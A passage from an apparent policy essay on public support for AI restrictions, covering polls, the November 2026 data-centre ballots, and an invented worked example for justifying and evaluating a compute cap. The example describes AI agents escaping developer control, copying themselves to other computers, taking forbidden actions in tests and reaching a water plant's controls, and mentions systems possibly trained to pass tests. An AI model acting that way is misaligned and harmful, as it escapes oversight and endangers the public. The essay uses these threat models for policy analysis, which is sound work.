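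The seven-country experiment gives another reason to expect this. People who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly, while left-right ideology made no difference. If a quiet period makes people think AI is less dangerous, their preference for safety may weaken too. This evidence is indirect, because Lundgren and Tallberg compared different people at one time and did not track how individuals' views changed. They compare AI to nuclear power, where accidents have strongly affected public opinion. An accident elsewhere could therefore renew support for a restriction, but governments cannot plan on one.

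### Whether AI decides anyone's vote

Support may also be broad without affecting elections. Fox News found that nearly eight in ten registered voters considered federal action on AI regulation urgent, and 40% called it extremely urgent. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which half said AI was moving too fast, but AI came last when they said which of 13 issues they cared about. An organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician whom the AI industry had campaigned against, commissioned the poll and had no reason to want that result.

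These findings are compatible, because a voter can call AI regulation urgent when a pollster asks about nothing else and still choose a candidate because of rent or health care. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, reports that most of almost 6,200 Americans supported strong measures to regulate AI and were willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The sample concentrated on six states, five of them Republican-leaning, and included a separate national group. It is easy to promise to vote against a candidate who does not yet have a name and a party, and many people who do so will probably not keep the promise. The disaster studies found a similar gap between what people said and how they voted.

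AI can matter politically even if voters rank it low among their concerns. If 3% of voters would switch parties over a restriction and the rest ignored it, that 3% could decide a close election. But the people most likely to switch may be those who lose something definite, such as workers at a cancelled data centre, rather than those the restriction protects from an uncertain harm.

### The data-centre ballots of November 2026

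Americans have also voted on something close to an AI restriction. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. The industry lost nearly all of them, Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). According to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026), its only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, and opponents elsewhere cited utility bills, water use and air pollution.

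These votes are better evidence than a poll because they had consequences. On this subject, at least, they also roughly matched what people had told pollsters. Earlier in the year, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Of those who took a side, 70% were opposed.

But unlike the usual precautionary restriction, a local limit on data centres has a benefit that voters can see as soon as the developer leaves. A voter who blocks a data centre avoids a higher bill or more noise. The losses fall mainly on the developer, and on residents who wanted the jobs or tax revenue. The voter can still use every AI product, because the company can build somewhere else. Under a national compute cap, people would see the loss but not the benefit.

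Votes against a data centre should not be counted as support for a cap if most opponents objected to the effects on their town, even though both kinds of restriction can affect the same building. Suppose 65% of a town votes against a data centre, and 25 points of this come from people who would drop their opposition if the developer paid for its own power and water. Once the developer offers to pay, only 40% are still opposed, although the computing power, and any danger it creates, is the same. Consistent with this explanation, Russell and colleagues found that the most appealing approach to data centres was one that protected consumers from high costs and environmental harm.

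In the AI Policy Institute survey, support for banning a local data centre fell from 57% to 38% when the alternative was to allow it with guardrails on the AI it would run, including safety and transparency rules and retraining for workers. These guardrails would not lower electricity bills or save water, so some people seem to oppose data centres because they distrust AI or fear for their jobs. Others may simply have found the word "guardrails" reassuring.

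Supporters of an AI restriction could legitimately cite its local side benefits. A cap that slowed the building of data centres might relieve pressure on some electricity grids, which residents could check on their bills. But supporters should not rely on this alone, because a company could find a clean, cheap power source, which would remove the local objection to data centres and leave the case for the cap no stronger than before.

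### What firm support would look like

Support for an AI restriction is firm if most people still back it after learning its price, waiting for its benefit and seeing nothing happen. Researchers could test much of this in one survey that describes a specific policy, such as a three-year halt to training models more powerful than today's, and offers compulsory guardrails as the alternative. The survey would randomly vary three details: a cost to the respondent's household of $0, $100 or $500 a year, a wait of two or ten years before the benefit, and whether the halt was new or had already lasted three years without a serious accident.

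With 6,000 respondents, 2,000 would see each price and 3,000 would see each version of the other two details, which would usually be enough to detect differences of four or five points. If support were 60% when the halt was new and 45% after three quiet years, the 15-point fall would be an estimate of the support lost to the preparedness paradox. The researchers would also have to compare support at a realistic price, so the government would first need to publish its estimate of what the restriction costs a household. On existing figures, support for compulsory review before release could fall almost 15 points from 65% and remain a majority, while a temporary ban starts with only 21% support when guardrails are the alternative.

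People accept a hypothetical future more easily than a real one, so a stronger test would follow the same people for several years after a restriction began, recording both their opinions and their losses. It would need more than one follow-up, because opinion can take years to change, as it did on the Y2K repairs. Researchers should also look separately at people who use AI every day and people whose jobs depend on it, because a national majority could hide a collapse in support among those who lose the most.

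Public support would also have to survive an organised campaign against the restriction. In the experiment on disaster prevention, support fell only modestly when people read one opposing argument, but AI companies could advertise for months and point to specific products that customers were missing. A referendum on delaying a product people wanted would show whether support survives such a campaign. The data-centre votes did not show this, because nobody had to give up a product.

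The most relevant evidence for politicians would be how legislators who vote for a restriction do at the next election. If Congress passed one, researchers could compare members from similar districts who voted for and against it. The comparison would still be biased, because members who expected a restriction to lose them votes would be the least likely to support it.

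## Write the case for an AI restriction: a worked example

Legislators who vote for an AI restriction will probably have to defend it after a year or two in which nothing went wrong. That will be easier if officials published the full case on the day the restriction began, before anyone knew the outcome. The example below and all its figures are invented.

Suppose a government imposes a one-year cap on the compute used to train AI systems. Economists expect the cap to cost the country $200 billion. Officials fear that AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, will escape their developers' control within the next ten years and do $10 trillion of damage. They think the cap would cut this risk by a fifth, because safety researchers would have a year to improve their methods before anyone in the country built a stronger system.

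### Check how much error the case can survive

In billions of dollars, the cap's break-even probability is:

p* = 200 / (0.2 × 10,000) = 10%

Suppose officials put the chance of the catastrophe at 15% without the cap and 12% with it. Three percentage points of $10 trillion is $300 billion, so the cap's expected benefit is $100 billion more than its cost. Someone who puts the chance at 5% without the cap, and thinks the cap would also cut it by a fifth, expects only $100 billion of benefit and should oppose it.

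| Change to the assumptions | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The cap is half as effective | 20% |
| The cap costs twice as much | 20% |
| Both | 40% |
| The harm is five years away, discounted at 3% a year | 12% |
| The harm is five years away, discounted at 7% a year | 14% |

Either of the large errors would reverse the decision, because 20% is more than the officials' estimate of 15%. At 15%, the cap stops being worthwhile if it costs more than $300 billion or cuts the risk by less than about 13%. Officials should publish both limits.

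They should also explain how they got the fifth. In this example, they think developers in their own country cause half of the danger, and that a year of research would remove 40% of that half, or 20% of the total. If two-thirds of the danger came from abroad, the cap would cut the total by only 13%, and the case would have no margin left. The benefit of a national cap therefore depends heavily on what foreign developers do, which the government does not control.

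The cap also has to be better than a milder rule. Suppose compulsory testing before release would cost $50 billion and cut the risk by 8%, which gives a break-even probability of about 6%. The cap would cost another $150 billion and cut the risk by another 12 percentage points, so the break-even probability for choosing it over testing is 12.5%. The officials' estimate of 15% is just high enough to justify the cap. A legislator who puts the probability of the danger at 10% should vote for the testing rule and against the cap.

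### What to publish on the first day

The document should begin with the danger and the steps that lead to it, so that outsiders can examine each step. In this example, developers train larger systems, which can work for days without supervision. Testers cannot reliably stop these systems from exceeding their instructions. One system then copies itself to other computers and interferes with payments or power supplies. The cap is meant to interrupt this sequence by giving researchers time to improve the controls. Officials could measure progress by reporting how often the strongest available systems take a forbidden action in official tests, here 20% of runs. They have to assume that the risk of catastrophe is proportional to this rate, and they should say that nobody knows whether it is.

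The forecast should cover the year both with and without the cap. Without it, officials expect the rate of forbidden actions to fall from 20% to 15%, because researchers would make some progress anyway. With it, they expect 9%, which is 40% lower than the rate without the cap. They should also say that they do not expect a catastrophe this year in either case, since a 15% risk of catastrophe spread evenly over ten years is about 1.5% a year. Publishing that figure at the start makes it harder for officials to claim credit for a quiet year later, or for critics to treat one as proof that the officials were wrong.

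The document should also show who would bear the $200 billion. Developers and their investors might bear $90 billion, chip makers and builders $50 billion, and people waiting for better products, including patients waiting for new medicines, $60 billion. In a country of 130 million households, the total is about $1,540 per household. Officials should also name those who would gain, such as foreign rivals and smaller domestic developers, and disclose any company that helped write the rule.

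The law should make the cap lapse after 12 months unless the legislature renews it, and the document should state what evidence would justify renewing it. On the figures above, a second year would be worthwhile only if the cap cut the danger from domestic systems by at least 27%. For example, if comparable foreign systems take forbidden actions in 15% of test runs, domestic systems would have to do so in 11% or fewer. The cap should end early if its expected cost passes $300 billion, or if several independent teams with full access to the systems spend three months trying to defeat the new controls and fail. These conditions should not include the number of accidents, because officials expect none.

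Finally, the document should name evaluators who neither proposed the cap nor will run it. They have to start before it takes effect, because nobody can go back and measure the systems as they were. The Y2K spending went largely unevaluated. For this cap, even 0.1% of the cost would pay for a $200 million evaluation. Parliament could appoint two teams, one led by a known sceptic, fix their budgets in law and let them publish without a minister's approval.

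It will be hard to make the evaluators independent. Few people understand the most advanced systems well enough to judge them, and many of those have worked for a developer or campaigned for a restriction. The evaluators would also depend on developers for data, so the law would have to require developers to hand it over. Critics could still discount the findings if the government had chosen the evaluators, as with WHO's review of the 2009 flu response.

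### Gather evidence of a harm that did not happen

Four kinds of evidence could help the evaluators, though each has a serious weakness.

Tests on a system that the restriction has kept out of use give the most direct evidence. Because a compute cap leaves no finished model to test, the government could license a single training run above the cap, in a guarded facility, and let evaluators compare the result with systems below the limit. If the larger system took forbidden actions in 30% of runs and the smaller ones in 12%, officials would have evidence that the cap was aimed at the right thing. But the licensed run would create the system the government feared, and a thief could copy it. Officials would also have to announce the exemption on the first day. A reassuring result could also mislead, because a system that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing 300 test runs without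 a failure. If customers then used it a million times a day, it would fail about 10,000 times a day.

A log of near misses records events that could have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. Suppose that five times in a year an AI agent gets into a system it should not be able to reach, and that each time the chance of disaster is one in ten. The chance of getting through the year without a disaster is 59%. To the public, that year looks the same as a year with no incidents, but anyone who reads the log can see that another such year would carry a 41% risk of disaster. The log's weakness is that it includes only the events somebody notices and reports. If developers report 40 near misses before the cap and 60 during it, the danger may have grown, or the new rules may have made people more willing to report. If developers used to report one event in five and now report one in two, the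 true number has fallen from 200 to 120.

Comparing developers under the cap with developers elsewhere helps to separate the cap's effect from progress that would have happened anyway. If the rate of forbidden actions falls by eight percentage points at home and by five abroad, we can credit the cap with only three. The same comparison would not work for the catastrophe itself, which would probably harm countries with and without the cap. Foreign developers may also copy methods that researchers at home develop during the cap, which would make the cap look less useful than it was. If some developers move abroad to avoid the cap, the two groups will no longer contain the same kinds of company.

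Writing forecasts down in advance stops people from adjusting their expectations afterwards. Before the legislature votes, officials could ask supporters and opponents of the cap to predict the same measurements, first with the cap and then without it. Evaluators can score each forecast by squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower scores are better. An 80% forecast of an event that happened scores 0.04, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25. Evaluators can only ever score one set of forecasts, because if the government adopts the cap, nobody will find out what the year would have been like without it. A forecaster who did well on the questions that could be scored deserves somewhat more trust on the others, but this evidence is indirect and worth little if the questions were easy.

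### People often count near misses as successes

Even a complete log may not persuade people. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants gave the manager similar ratings after a success and after a near miss, in which luck had saved the mission, but significantly different ratings after a failure.

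In a second set of experiments, Dillon and Tinsley gave two groups the same data on past failures, but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. That group chose a riskier option. They felt safer, although they had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. So a government that publishes only a probability of harm from AI may not change how safe people feel.

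The same thing happened with hurricanes. According to ASIS's *Prior Near-Misses Make People Overconfident in Emergency Situations* (2011), Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin asked about 100 MBA students and other people with an interest in risk whether they would buy flood insurance for a house in a hurricane-prone area. One group heard nothing about past storms, another heard of a near miss the year before, and another heard of near misses in each of the past three seasons. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* reports that people who knew of near misses bought less insurance, and some bought none. In a second study, people who knew of near misses were also less willing to evacuate. Experts in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the public, so an AI regulator's staff may make it too.

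How people interpret a near miss seems to matter most. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied household evacuation, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. People took more risks after a near miss when they saw it as a disaster that did not occur, but took more precautions when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that people who heard about a harmless near miss became more optimistic, and that this optimism explained why they protected themselves less. Their general willingness to take risks did not change.

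These were mostly hypothetical choices. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a field study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of two hurricanes in 1996. Bertha spared South Carolina and struck North Carolina, and the researchers asked whether South Carolinians who had evacuated unnecessarily were less willing to leave when Fran approached. The earlier evacuation played only a minor part in their decisions. People who evacuate may remember a storm differently from people who stay and escape harm, so the two findings do not necessarily conflict.

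Organisations with good records can overlook near misses as well. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) found that American airlines improved their procedures after their own and other airlines' accidents, but learned from near misses only when there were obvious signs of a major risk (summarised in The Daily Universe, *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could improve safety*, 2016). Madsen thought that airlines already paid more attention to near misses than any other industry. An AI company with a shorter history of keeping such records would probably do worse.

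When officials publish a near miss, they should say what harm it could have done and what prevented it. If an engineer happened to notice an AI agent inside a water company's controls, luck prevented the harm, and the company has a problem to fix. If an automatic barrier stopped the agent, the event is evidence that the barrier works. Officials who called every blocked attempt a narrow escape would be exaggerating, and people would be right to trust them less.

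### People judge decisions by how they turned out

The first-day document lets people judge the decision by what the government knew at the time. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, showed how hard people find this. They asked 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate medical decisions from −3 (inexcusably wrong) to 3 (clearly right). In one case, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a heart operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, though 8% of patients died from it. His doctor went ahead. The same students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

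The odds were the same in both versions, so the outcome was not evidence of how well the doctor had reasoned. Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes ought to count. Seven said no, but as a group they still rated the successful decisions higher.

The original experiment was small, and each student saw both versions. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the heart case online with 692 people, each of whom read only one version. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Unlike the Pennsylvania students, most of these participants thought the outcome ought to count. Only 44 said it should not, and even their average ratings were 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a death. A minister who asks voters to ignore the outcome is therefore asking for something many reject in principle.

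Another of Baron and Hershey's experiments is closer to the problem of precaution, because participants learned what would have happened otherwise. Forty people rated choices between gambles on a scale from −30 to 30. In one, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. People rated his choice 15.1 if they learned the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 if they learned it would have paid $300. They rated caution more highly when they knew it had avoided a loss. After a compute cap, nobody can see the loss it avoided, so people have to imagine it, and those who already think the danger was small will imagine that the country gave up $200 billion for nothing.

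Baron and Hershey also found that people approved of a precaution that could not help. In this case, a woman had a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her doctor had agreed to treat it at once only if the chance was at least 20%. An X-ray was pointless by this rule, because even a positive result would have raised the chance only to about 17%. Participants still rated the doctor 11.2 for ordering the X-ray when it missed a cancer the woman had, and −1.0 for not ordering it when she was healthy. Few people would have worked out the 17%, but the result supports John Quiggin's view that managers were safer checking everything for the Y2K bug. It also means that a popular AI restriction may be useless, so evaluators have to measure its effect separately from its popularity.

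Publishing the reasoning early should reduce outcome bias a little. Baron and Hershey accept that judging by the outcome can be sensible when nobody knows what the decision-maker knew, because a bad result is then a clue to a bad decision. Once a government has published its probabilities, people need such clues less. Aiyer and colleagues also cite experiments by Sezer and others, in which people showed less outcome bias if the researchers pointed out the decision-maker's intentions before asking them to judge. A government could apply this by reprinting the first-day document at the front of its report on the year.

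### Write the account after a quiet year

In the invented example, the year passes without a catastrophe. The evaluators find that domestic systems now take forbidden actions in 12% of test runs, while foreign systems fell from 20% to 15%, as officials had predicted for systems without a cap. The gap is three points instead of the expected six, so the cap was half as effective as officials had thought. The government could publish this account:

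> No catastrophe occurred this year, but we did not expect one with or without the cap, so its absence is not evidence that the cap worked. Systems built here took forbidden actions in 12% of tests, down from 20%. We had forecast 9%, and had said we would ask for a second year only if the figure was 11% or lower. In five incidents, only luck prevented serious damage. In one, an AI agent reached the controls of a water plant, and an engineer noticed because she had come back for her coat. We now put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 17%, up from 15%. The cap cost $200 billion, and we estimate it was worth about $170 billion. We will let it lapse and propose compulsory testing before release instead.

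The $170 billion is a tenth of 17% of $10 trillion, because the cap removed a tenth of the risk. Imposing the cap was reasonable on the first-day figures, because the expected benefit of $300 billion was more than the $200 billion cost. On the new figures, renewing it would be a mistake. A government can say both without contradicting itself, since the evaluators learned something during the year that nobody knew at the start.

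Ruth and Martin, who disagreed earlier about whether a restriction had worked, would still read this account differently. Suppose Ruth trusted the mechanism and expected the cap to cut the risk by 40%, which made her break-even probability 5%. Martin expected a 5% cut, which made his 40%. The quiet year should hardly change either one's estimate of the danger. Even someone who started at 15% and thought the cap did nothing should only drop to about 14%.

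Ruth is likely to count the calm as a success, so the government should correct her even though she is a supporter:

> You expected a year of research to make these systems much safer, but they are only somewhat safer. Researchers waited four months for access to the developers' systems, which may explain part of the shortfall. There has been no disaster, but there would probably have been none without the cap either.

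Martin needs evidence that he can check, including the points on which it might be wrong:

> You doubted that the cap would achieve much, and you were closer to the truth than we were. The evaluators, one of whom shared your doubts, found that it cut the risk by about a tenth. The forecasts, test records and comparison with foreign systems are public. The estimate may be too low if foreign developers copied our researchers' methods, or too high if developers here trained their systems to pass the tests, which the evaluators could not rule out.

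If both accept the evaluators' result, Ruth's break-even probability rises from 5% to 20% and Martin's falls from 40% to 20%. They then agree about what the cap did, though they may still disagree about the danger. Martin could reasonably refuse to lower his figure that far, because inferring the risk of catastrophe from test results still requires an assumption.

The two messages contain the same facts because reporters will compare them. The government should also require the evaluators to publish again after five and ten years, so that someone still has the job of explaining the cap. Hardly anyone had that job for the Y2K repairs.

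### Signs that a case is failing

Journalists, legislators and voters can look for the following signs without understanding the technology. Most of the examples come from precautions that were defensible in other ways, so a single sign does not prove that a restriction is wrong.

| Failure | Sign | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated forecast | Experts give a probability, and officials announce a certainty | In 1976 the US health secretary wrote that swine flu "will kill" a million Americans |
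| Missing end date | Officials cannot say what evidence would end the restriction | None of the four UK governments entered the first COVID-19 lockdown with a plan for leaving it |
| Self-evaluation | The only report comes from the people who ran the programme | The final report of the US Y2K council mostly described the council's own work |
| Shifting purpose | Officials defend the restriction with a reason that was not in the original case | After January 2000, officials pointed to the new computers that the Y2K money had bought |
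| Missing costs | The estimate leaves out people who lose something other than money | UK governments did not adequately consider the foreseeable harm from COVID-19 restrictions |
| Calm as proof | Officials cite the absence of harm and offer no other evidence | The seller of tiger repellent in New York |
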